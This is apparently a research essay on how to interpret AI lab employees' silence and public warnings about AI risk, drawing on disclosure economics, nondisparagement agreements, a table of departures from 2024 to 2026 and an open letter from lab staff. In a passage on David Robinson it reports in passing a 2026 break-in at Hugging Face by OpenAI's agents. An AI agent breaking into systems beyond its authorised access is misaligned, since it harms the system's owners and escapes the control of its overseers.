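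The observer also has to know who signed. With the same 60% and 20% but no knowledge of whether a particular person signed, silence lowers the probability that the person is alarmed to 47%. Even if every alarmed leaver signed and nobody else did, silence alone couldn't raise that probability above 50%, because 97% of the alarmed would be silent and so would 98% of the rest, since contented people rarely say so publicly.

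Silence can be strong evidence of alarm when a contented person would normally have spoken. Suppose a journalist asks a former employee, "Do you think the company tested its last model properly?" If 60% of alarmed people would decline to answer but only 10% of the rest would, declining raises the probability of alarm from 50% to 86%. A nondisparagement agreement wouldn't explain a contented person's refusal, because it leaves people free to praise the company. But many contented people avoid journalists too. If 90% of alarmed people and 70% of the rest would decline, the probability rises only from 50% to 56%.

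People already seem to reason roughly like this. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* examines why listeners often believe an unflattering claim that someone fails to deny. It suggests that speakers are often silent because a constraint, such as the need to be accurate, keeps them from saying what they would like the audience to believe. Two studies supported the idea that listeners infer this. A former employee who owns shares in a lab would presumably like to say that its tests were thorough, so a listener may wonder why they won't. The refusal is less telling if the employee can't discuss the tests without revealing confidential information.

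### Why hiding bad news sometimes fails

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where a seller knows more than a buyer. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but can't label it falsely.

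A sensible buyer will assume that an unlabelled apple box is empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have charged more by writing "at least three" on it. By the same reasoning, the buyer will assume that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well label every box accurately.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer treats anything the salesman withholds as bad news, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom pointed out that this result requires the buyer to know when the salesman is withholding something. He suggested a way to relax that assumption but left the analysis for later work.

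Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about news that would affect the share price. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has any news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017), which builds on Dye's work, gives the example of a company that may or may not have learned whether a new product is viable. A manager announces good news but says nothing about bad news, and investors can't distinguish that silence from the silence of a manager who has no news. Since they can't assume the worst about every silent company, managers can hide bad news successfully.

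Suppose that half the apple sellers have no labels, buyers can't tell which sellers these are, and a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. A seller with labels will use one only if the box holds more apples than buyers expect to find in an unlabelled box, which works out at about 41. Out of every 100 sellers, 50 have no labels, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. About 21 others have labels but don't use them because their boxes hold fewer than 41 apples. Those boxes hold about 21 on average. The average across both groups is 41, so buyers are right to expect that many. If only 10% of sellers had no labels, buyers would still expect about 24 apples in an unlabelled box, rather than none.

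Dye's argument is about managers who may have nothing to report, but it also applies to people whose contracts stop them from reporting what they know. The argument requires only an innocent-looking explanation for silence that the audience can't rule out.

### What hidden agreements change

Grossman's reasoning would apply to a lab's former employees if no agreements restricted their speech and the alarmed ones badly wanted to warn the public. The most alarmed would speak first, and the public could gradually conclude that those who stayed silent had little to report. A secret nondisparagement agreement prevents that inference, because the public can't tell a contented employee from an alarmed one who has signed.

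A ban on criticism helps a lab more when the ban is secret, because former employees' silence then looks like approval. Once outsiders learn of such bans, they discount that silence, even from former employees who are content with the lab, so it helps the lab less.

Grossman's argument still applies to the lab itself, which knows what its standard contracts contain and can usually publish them. A lab that has never asked anyone to promise silence can easily say so. If it won't answer a direct question about this, readers have good reason to suspect that it has asked some people. A careful partial answer deserves the same suspicion. "We don't include such clauses in new contracts" probably means that some old contracts have them.

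The same reading would have been correct for Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research by "less than" a factor of two, since the company's private central estimate was just below two.

People tend to be less suspicious of silence than they should be according to the theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which a sender could reveal or withhold a piece of information and a receiver had to guess it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust could take advantage of it.

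The public gets very little feedback on what lab employees' silence meant. A player in an experiment may learn within a minute that the hidden number was low, but someone who assumed in 2020 that a lab's silence about its contracts hid nothing bad had to wait until 2024 to learn about OpenAI's contracts. Readers are therefore likely to judge labs too favorably when they leave things unsaid.

### Public declarations of freedom to speak

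Former staff can partly undo the effect of secret agreements by announcing that they are free to criticise. At the end of May 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, invited OpenAI's former employees to do so. It estimated that more than 500 of them might have signed the company's agreements, and found only five who had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Several of the former employees it listed had senior jobs in AI policy or in testing models for danger, some of them at government institutes.

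The name comes from warrant canaries. A phone or internet company may publish a sentence saying that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data, and delete the sentence if it receives one. Customers can then infer that it may have received a demand, without the company saying so. Unlike a warrant canary, the LessWrong proposal doesn't require anyone to make a statement in advance. If Bob and Joe say they are free to criticise OpenAI and Alice says nothing, Alice's silence becomes more noticeable.

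How noticeable silence is depends on how many former staff without an agreement say so. If half of a lab's former staff have agreements, and 60% of those without one declare it, the chance that a silent person has an agreement rises from 50% to 71%. If only 1% declare it, the chance rises to 50.3%. The scheme therefore works well only where such declarations are common.

Few of OpenAI's former staff said publicly that they had been released from their non-disparagement agreements, and participants in the discussion disagreed about why. Some were alarmed that people in policy and evaluation jobs hadn't said so, and wondered whether OpenAI had quietly failed to release them. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, replied that she was confident the company had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the release later told her that they were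 free, and many others had since confirmed the same, though most had not said so in public.

Piper's evidence is better than the count of public declarations, because she had asked people privately. But she reported that people who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably receive an email, though those she knew of could get released by writing to the company. The mutual agreements that OpenAI had excluded from the release also remained in force. She said one of these covered Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and thought others probably covered the OpenAI staff who had left to found Anthropic.

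Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had also signed and been released, listed more ordinary reasons for the lack of announcements. Some people were still deciding what to say, some were worried about remaining legal risks, and some didn't want their names attached to a controversy. Others didn't want to criticise their old employer, so they didn't think their release was important.

OpenAI's email freed one former employee from the ban on criticizing the company but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they couldn't announce their release without breaking that promise. They wrote back to ask for permission, and the company gave it. Someone who didn't ask might have stayed silent and seemed to still be bound by the ban.

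Another commenter raised a legal weakness. Warrant canaries rely on the idea that the US government has much less power to force people to lie than to forbid them to speak. A private contract might require speech, so a company could in theory make departing staff say they were free to speak when they weren't. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause, and a company that used it would risk a worse scandal than OpenAI's.

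A useful declaration gives a date and says which companies it covers, for example: "As of December 2026, I have no agreement with any AI company that limits my criticism of it, apart from protecting confidential information." Readers can then apply the figures for someone who is free to speak. If this person never criticises the lab, the probability of alarm in the earlier example falls to 42% rather than 49%. The declaration doesn't rule out other pressures, such as unvested equity or the hope of a job.

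Beth Barnes, who leads METR and used to work at OpenAI, supported a bolder idea in the same discussion, which she credited to "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano. A lab would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and its employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that would appear beside those statements. Barnes thought a promise to pause development at a certain level of danger would be a good candidate for underlining. A lack of caveats would be evidence that a statement was true if staff trusted the system, but it would be as hard to interpret as any other silence if they feared that managers could identify them.

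### Other reasons people stay quiet

Barnes's case suggests that nondisparagement agreements explain only a small part of the silence. She had signed OpenAI's, but said she couldn't recall fear of its financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought that if it influenced her at all, it was because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with secrets.

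Barnes thought that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs except with a few people they trusted. She put confidentiality agreements first among the causes. An employee worried by an unpublished test may stay silent rather than give a vague warning that nobody can check.

She also described informal ways labs can respond to criticism. They might become less willing to collaborate, enforce their secrecy rules more strictly against the critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Someone who would risk their own career may stay silent to protect a friend's. Loyalty can also keep people silent without any threat, for instance if their partner still works at the lab.

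Other people stay quiet to keep their influence. Barnes mentioned wanting to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner, and Hilton argued that people in policy jobs have an extra reason not to attack particular companies, because doing so would make them look partisan. Others may be saving a public warning for the moment when it could stop a dangerous release, so they can be very alarmed and still stay silent for years.

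*Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (Davis, 2017) discusses a 1975 book by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck about American government officials who disagreed deeply with a policy. Some resigned in protest, while others kept quiet out of loyalty to the team or concern for their careers. Weisband and Franck concluded that officials who spoke out were likely to face "ostracism, rather than respectability". Davis notes that the acceptable way to leave was to give a bland reason, such as wanting more time with family. A lab employee's cheerful farewell post may likewise be mostly politeness.

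An employee may stay silent about risk for many reasons unrelated to the lab. They may be ill, going through a divorce, or averse to publicity, or they may have moved into a different field. Others are bored with the subject after years of working on it, or have never had a call from a journalist.

These causes matter because they determine how many alarmed people would speak even if no contract stopped them. The earlier example assumed 30%. If the true figure is 5%, and 2% of people who are not alarmed would also speak, silence lowers the probability of alarm only from 50% to 49%, about the same as under a binding agreement. If 80% of alarmed people would speak, silence lowers it to 17%. The 80% figure might fit someone who writes about AI every week, has criticised three other labs by name and has plenty of money, but 5% is more realistic for a private person who left a month ago.

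One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested what would count as good evidence that an agreement had influenced a particular person. The person would have to be in a position of trust that required them to judge OpenAI, and say something bland. It would later have to emerge that they probably knew of something bad and left it out because of the nondisparagement agreement, not ordinary confidentiality. Silence alone cannot meet this demanding test.

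### Questions that confidentiality still allows

An interviewer can often replace silence with an answer by asking for opinions that don't depend on private information. Someone with a confidentiality agreement can usually answer these:

1. "Going only by what the company has published, is its safety policy good enough?" This lets the person use their expertise without revealing what they saw. Someone with a nondisparagement agreement can safely answer only if the answer is favourable, so it helps to ask about that agreement first.
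2. "What chance do you give that AI causes human extinction, and what would you have said before you took the job?" Two numbers reveal no secrets. If the estimate has risen, the interviewer shouldn't press for the internal event that changed it, because the person may then stop answering altogether.
3. "What should the company publish that it doesn't publish now?" A former employee may not be able to describe a test result, but can say that outsiders ought to see the results of a certain kind of test. The answer needs care, since people may suggest something because it would be useful in general, not because they know of a problem.
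4. "Would you encourage a friend who worries about AI to take a safety job there?" People may find this easier to answer frankly than a question about whether the company is dangerous. They may also recommend a lab they consider reckless, because they think it needs more careful staff, so the interviewer should ask why.
5. "Which subjects do you refuse to discuss whatever the truth is?" The interviewer should ask this at the start. If the person has already said that they never comment on unreleased models, their later refusal to discuss one reveals nothing. If they happily describe the testing of four models as thorough and then decline to discuss the fifth, the refusal deserves a follow-up.

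## Weighing the warnings of people who have left

A researcher who leaves a lab no longer has a job there to lose or unvested equity to protect. If those things were making researchers understate the risk, some of them should sound more alarmed after leaving. Leaving removes only part of the pressure, though, because confidentiality agreements continue and many former staff still own shares.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

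On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

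He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though some headlines said he had spent all three at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his inside knowledge concerned OpenAI. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* calls him "relatively junior".

Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any equity vests, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have given him $500,000 in equity.

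Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That gives him a slight interest in seeing Anthropic, its main rival, do badly, but he accused both companies in the same sentence.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because he thinks a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He can still call Anthropic irresponsible because he thinks it reckless to race towards AI that improves itself, even for a company that completes every test it has promised. But an outsider could reach the same judgment from public information. Coxon's account is mildly favourable to Anthropic on whether it had been skipping safety work, though four months gave him little time to notice.

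Coxon wrote in one post that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and "express fear privately" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He named nobody, and a junior researcher may not hear much of what executives say in private. The companies' leaders had also been warning publicly of extinction since 2023, so any understatement was presumably in how frightened they sounded. Still, he had worked at both companies, and several colleagues publicly agreed with his account of what people there believe.

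Coxon planned the announcement. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread almost at once. People with a message commonly arrange publicity in advance, so the planning is little evidence of whether he meant what he said.

### Twelve departures between 2024 and 2026

The table lists well-known departures from safety work, or over safety, at three labs. It includes people who spoke well of their former employer.

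| Person and role | Left | Claim on or after leaving | General or specific | Equity | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | May 2024 | OpenAI will build AI that is safe and beneficial | Specific, favourable | Still held some in 2025 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Specific | Unknown | Anthropic |
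| John Schulman, OpenAI cofounder and alignment lead | August 2024 | OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research | Specific, favourable | Unknown | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage, leader of OpenAI's AGI readiness team | October 2024 | No lab is ready for AGI, and neither is the world | General | Unknown | Independent work, then founded an auditing non-profit |
| Lilian Weng, OpenAI safety lead | November 2024 | The safety team would continue to thrive | Specific, favourable | Unknown | Thinking Machines |
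| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher | November 2024 | He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development | General at first | Unknown | Independent writing and research |
| Mrinank Sharma, leader of Anthropic's safeguards research | February 2026 | The world is "in peril" from AI and other crises | Mostly general | Unknown | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI research scientist | February 2026 | OpenAI's advertising repeats Facebook's mistakes | Specific | Unknown | Unknown |
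| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind safety researcher | July 2026 | AI could kill everyone, and time may be running out | General | Unknown | Unknown |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind safety researcher | Announced September 2026 | AI could do "immense harm" within five years | General | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic pretraining researcher | September 2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI acts responsibly | Both | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares; holds OpenAI equity | Unknown |
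| David Robinson, OpenAI safety transparency lead | Announced October 2026 | OpenAI's culture is "broken" | Specific | Unknown | Unknown |

Robinson's criticism is among the most detailed. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its main safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens the safeguards when something goes wrong, and that this has become too dangerous. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that a single human error can't cause a disaster.

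Robinson also wrote that he had "never encountered a colleague" with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI could easily rebut this if it employs such people. Its spokesperson instead said that the company pauses training or holds back models when necessary, and listed improvements to security and monitoring. These measures may be good, but they don't address his point about expertise.

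Sharma's warning is much harder to assess. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) quotes his letter about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI is only one. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) reports that he also described constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", which he had seen in himself, in the organisation and in society. He may have meant a particular decision at Anthropic, but readers can't tell which one, or whether the description would fit most employers equally well.

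Both DeepMind researchers made general claims. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) quotes Chughtai's fear of "running out of time", while Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) covers Engels. They spoke in September, about two months before Google said it wouldn't hold former staff to its lifetime ban on criticism. It isn't public whether either had signed the ban, but even if they had, they could have made these statements without much risk. Hitzig, who left OpenAI after it had dropped its standard ban, criticised a specific business decision. This difference would be expected if contracts restrict specific claims more than general ones, but three people are far too few to establish a pattern.

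### Leavers who spoke well of OpenAI

Weng's farewell message, in which she wrote that she was proud of her team, may have been mostly politeness. She then joined a start-up founded by a former colleague.

Schulman's statement is more informative, since he addressed the suspicion directly. He denied leaving over a lack of support for alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He was about to join a competitor, and OpenAI had already dropped its standard ban on criticism, so he was under less pressure to flatter the company than people who had left earlier.

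Schulman's account appears to contradict that of Leike, who had left three months before. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to Leike and Sutskever's Superalignment team, but Leike wrote that in his last months the team had been "struggling for compute". Schulman and Leike may both have described their own experience accurately. OpenAI had good reason to treat safety researchers better after the publicity about Leike's departure, and Schulman may have had an easier relationship with management. Figures for the computing power each team actually received would help settle the question.

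### What leavers said before and after

The most direct test of understatement compares a person's public statements as an employee with what the same person said after leaving.

| Person | In public while employed | In public after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | In July 2023, wrote with Sutskever that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody had a solution for controlling it | OpenAI's safety culture had come second to "shiny products" |
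| Brundage | In 2020, led a large report that called existing rules and norms insufficient for responsible AI development | No lab is ready for AGI; in March 2025, OpenAI was misrepresenting the history of an earlier release |
| Robinson | Helped write OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw its launch reports | OpenAI is not nearly careful enough |
| Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment | In October 2025, criticised OpenAI's legal demands to a small non-profit | In October 2026, criticised OpenAI for saying too little about why it fired three safety researchers |

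Leike's general view of the danger barely changed, since he had already put his name to a warning of extinction on OpenAI's own website. When he left, he added criticism of the company. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", so he must have held at least part of this view while he was still there. This is the clearest example in the table of a researcher keeping a specific criticism from the public. He may have done so out of loyalty, or because he hoped to win the argument internally, rather than out of fear. The shortage of computing power in his last months was also new and may have turned a tolerable disagreement into a reason to leave.

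Brundage's statements look much the same before and after he left OpenAI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writes that Brundage led a team working on policies for both the company and society, and the newsletter Obsolete reports that OpenAI disbanded the team when he left. In the essay explaining why he left, he wrote that no lab was ready for AGI, but that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He criticized OpenAI more sharply five months later, but he was responding to a document it had just published, so he couldn't have made that criticism as an employee. However, he had also given limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving, which suggests that some of what he wanted to say had gone unpublished.

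The contrast is greatest for Robinson, but it is also the hardest to interpret. His public work as an employee consisted of company documents, and a launch report would not normally include its compiler's personal views on the company's culture. New events explain part of the change, because he cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, but they don't explain his complaint about missing expertise, which must have built up over years. Robinson attributed the lack of reform to overwork rather than fear, writing that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes.

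Achiam was about as critical inside the company as outside it. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he accepted after leaving that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled. His measured response to this new event, compared with his earlier criticism, suggests that he hadn't been hiding a much harsher opinion, at least not one he wanted to publish later.

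In 2023, while at OpenAI, Sutskever sent independent board members a memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of "a consistent pattern of lying". In his farewell post in May 2024, he expressed confidence in OpenAI under Altman's leadership. The memo became public in 2025 through his testimony in the Musk lawsuit. Sutskever may have changed his mind before he left, since he publicly regretted his part in the board's brief removal of Altman. He also had a mutual nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI. His case shows how much a courteous farewell can differ from what the same person wrote privately a few months earlier, although the memo concerned Altman's honesty rather than the probability of catastrophe.

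Some of these five people made more specific criticisms after leaving, but the five changed little in how dangerous they said AI was in general. Adler, Chughtai and Engels fit this pattern less well, because their best-known warnings about AI as a whole came only after they had left. They may have held these warnings back as employees. However, Chughtai spoke about two months after leaving and six days after Coxon's thread. Leaving had evidently not been enough to make him speak, and the attention to Coxon may have made speaking easier or made it seem more worthwhile.

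A better test would be to ask lab staff for a private estimate of the risk, then ask the same people for a public one a year after they leave. If someone gave 30% in private, 10% in an interview the same month and 30% in public after leaving, the interview figure would be hard to explain except as an understatement. But the private estimates almost never become public.

### The court brief of April 2025

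In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Their case is a test of what people say once a company releases them from a ban on criticism. Their brief opposed a plan to end the non-profit parent's control of OpenAI's business. They argued that OpenAI had used this control to persuade staff and recruits that safety would come before profit, and that ending it would violate the company's mission.

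Some of the twelve, including Jacob Hilton, had signed the old departure agreement, so before May 2024 they would have risked their equity by telling a court that OpenAI was about to betray its purpose. Their participation fits the view that the agreements had suppressed criticism.

New events explain the brief at least as well. OpenAI announced the plan only in December 2024, so nobody could have objected to it earlier. The agreement also can't explain the timing of every signatory's criticism, since Kokotajlo had never signed it, and Adler and Rosie Campbell left after OpenAI had dropped the standard clause.

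The brief is better evidence that these people meant what they said, because any of them who still held equity were opposing a change that investors wanted and that might well have made their equity more valuable. But it is mostly evidence about OpenAI's promises to its staff, and someone could agree with all of it and still think the risk of extinction is small.

### How few leavers speak

The people in the table are a small and unusual share of those who have left. Fortune named ten people, including Leike and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI's work on the dangers of AGI by August 2024. Kokotajlo estimated at the time that about half of a group of roughly thirty had left. Leike was the only one of the ten to criticise the company at once, though Todor Markov and Jeffrey Wu joined the brief the next year. Sutskever and Schulman made favourable statements, and the other five don't seem to have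 published any prominent criticism.

The proportion is much smaller among former staff from all departments. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's departure agreements by May 2024, and others left over the following year. Twelve signatories would be less than 2.5% of that group. Many of the rest had worked in sales or administration and had no special knowledge of AI risk. A count limited to safety staff would be more useful, but labs don't publish one.

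Differences in willingness to speak can distort the public's picture of what departing researchers think. Suppose 200 safety researchers leave their labs and 60 of them are alarmed. If 30% of the alarmed researchers speak out, and 5% of the other 140 say publicly that they aren't worried, the public hears 18 warnings and 7 reassurances. A newspaper reader who went by those statements would conclude that 72% of the researchers who left are alarmed, when the true figure is 30%.

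Beliefs about how dangerous AI is are not the only difference between people who resign in protest and those who stay. Carlsmith, for example, joined a lab despite thinking the danger was very great. Two equally worried researchers can make opposite choices because one thinks a lab can be improved from within and the other no longer does. Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for change. The resignations may therefore reflect falling trust in particular companies more than changing estimates of extinction risk.

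### What a public resignation can bring

Researchers who leave with a warning can gain from it as well as lose. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, and a week after his essay appeared he spoke with Simon on national radio (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). A little-known researcher can quickly gain an audience of millions, which could lead to a book contract or a job in advocacy.

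Some former staff have built careers on their independence. Brundage founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of labs, so he has a professional interest in persuading people that labs need auditing. After OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays on how fast AI would advance and started an investment fund that had raised more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a competitor that Obsolete says was started by an earlier wave of departing OpenAI safety staff, and where criticizing OpenAI is unlikely to hurt anyone's prospects.

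None of this shows that these people exaggerated. Brundage had argued for outside scrutiny of AI developers years before he founded an organisation to provide it. Most people who leave can't count on such rewards, because journalists lose interest in resignations that resemble earlier ones. Those who expect to work at another lab may also do better by leaving quietly.

爱范儿 describes a popular demand that anyone who resigns from an AI company over conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Such disclosure would be useful, since equity is unknown for most of the people in the table. The same article repeats a jibe that these people have made enough money in AI to say whatever they like about it. The commenter meant to accuse them of hypocrisy, but if the jibe is true, it supports the case that staff understate risk, because it implies that they hold back their opinions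 until they have enough money to express them.

### What giving up money shows

Coxon's lost shares and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement are good reasons to believe both men meant what they said. People rarely give up a large sum to support a claim they think is false. How easily they could have kept the money matters more than the amount. Coxon, for example, could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then posted the same warning. But his OpenAI equity may have made the loss easier to bear, and he may also have disliked the job for other reasons.

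The same sacrifice is much stronger evidence that an employee is alarmed than that their warning is correct. Suppose that 10% of alarmed employees would resign and forfeit their shares, compared with 0.5% of the others, who might leave for personal reasons and mention safety to look principled. An alarmed employee is then 20 times as likely to do it. If there was a 50% chance that an employee was alarmed, seeing them give up their shares raises it to about 95%.

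Now suppose that 60% of the staff would be alarmed at a reckless lab and 40% at a careful one, because thoughtful people disagree about the evidence. An employee chosen in advance would then have a 6.2% chance of making the sacrifice at the reckless lab and a 4.3% chance at the careful one. Seeing that employee make it raises the probability that the lab is reckless from 50% to only 59%. Even 59% is too high if the observer learned of the case from the news, because among thousands of employees a few are likely to resign on principle whatever the lab does, and the news reports those few.

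Someone may give up a fortune because of a mistaken forecast, so a sacrifice can't make up for missing evidence. An engineer who thought a lab's excessive caution was delaying cures for disease could resign just as sincerely and forfeit just as much. To judge whether a warning is accurate, a reader has to look at what the person claims and who could check it. OpenAI's records would show how much computing power Leike's team received, and a list of its safety staff would show whether Robinson was right about their experience. Coxon's belief that Anthropic will have to cut corners is harder to check, but later evaluators and employees may be able to tell whether it did.

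## Comparing what current staff say in public and in anonymous surveys

Current staff still have a salary, unvested equity and influence to lose. If this makes them understate the risk in public, they should give higher estimates in anonymous surveys. But many people are more careful under their own name, whoever employs them. A professor who privately believes the risk is 40% may say 20% in an interview just to avoid looking foolish. So if lab ties do make staff understate the risk, the gap between anonymous and named answers should also be larger among current staff than among researchers without ties to a lab.

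Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab staff put the chance of extinction at 15% on average when named and 25% when anonymous, while university researchers say 18% and 22%. The gap is 10 percentage points for lab staff and 4 for university researchers, so ties to the labs would account for about 6 points of understatement. If lab staff gave higher figures when named than when anonymous, that would suggest they exaggerate the risk in public.

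This comparison needs four averages: the public and anonymous answers of frontier lab staff, and those of other researchers, all to the same question. The best-known surveys publish answers without names, but they mostly don't separate frontier lab staff from everyone else. The named statements come from people who chose to speak, often in response to the news. This evidence can rule out some strong versions of the suspicion that lab jobs affect what researchers say about risk, but it can't measure the gap between what staff say in public and what they say anonymously.

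### Warnings under employees' own names

On 8 September 2026, two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, about the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he thought the risk from current models was low.

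Hubinger's figure is a lower bound, so he could have written it honestly whether he privately believed 11% or 60%. It shows that a senior employee felt able to publish a frightening number, but not that he published his full estimate.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that no existing method can robustly align AI, and that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

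Marks's most useful claim for judging whether staff understate risk is that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to own the most equity, so this counts against the view that money makes people less worried. But Marks gave no figures, and senior staff may voice their fears more freely at work because their careers are safer. They may also know more about unreleased models, or have joined when the labs were small and worry about AI was a common reason to apply. An anonymous survey that recorded seniority would help test whether junior staff are hiding their fears. If they are, the gap between them and senior staff should shrink when nobody can identify them.

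Staff at OpenAI have made similar claims. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that researchers at both companies publicly supported Coxon's warning.

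Nearly all of these are general claims. Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's lack of a plan comes closest to a specific one, but Anthropic had already hired Carlsmith despite much the same remark from him. Gaydio also mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Hubinger's opinion of that decision would be better evidence of his freedom to criticise Anthropic than his estimate of extinction risk is.

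The statements show that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stops all its staff from making alarming forecasts, but they are weak evidence about specific claims.

### What the July 2026 letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026 and had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

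In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, although people sometimes describe the letter as a call for a slowdown. The signatories also didn't mention extinction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign the letter as honestly as someone who puts it at 60%.

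Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, called the letter "softpedaling". The letter's opening line says that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who give AI a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others who give it 90% or more. thezvi agreed that the wording was softer than he wanted, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile because it attracted more signatures.

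The mild wording also hides large differences among the signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the public list on the day it appeared. The list includes Coxon, David Robinson, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who all later gave much stronger warnings or criticism when they explained why they had left. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn had also signed by name. A reader of the list in July could not have distinguished these people from colleagues who were content with their employer.

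Seventy signatories added public comments, and some went well beyond the letter. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than humans while nobody knows how to control them. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Scholz's comment is one of the few that criticise the writer's own employer, though it doesn't mention a particular decision.

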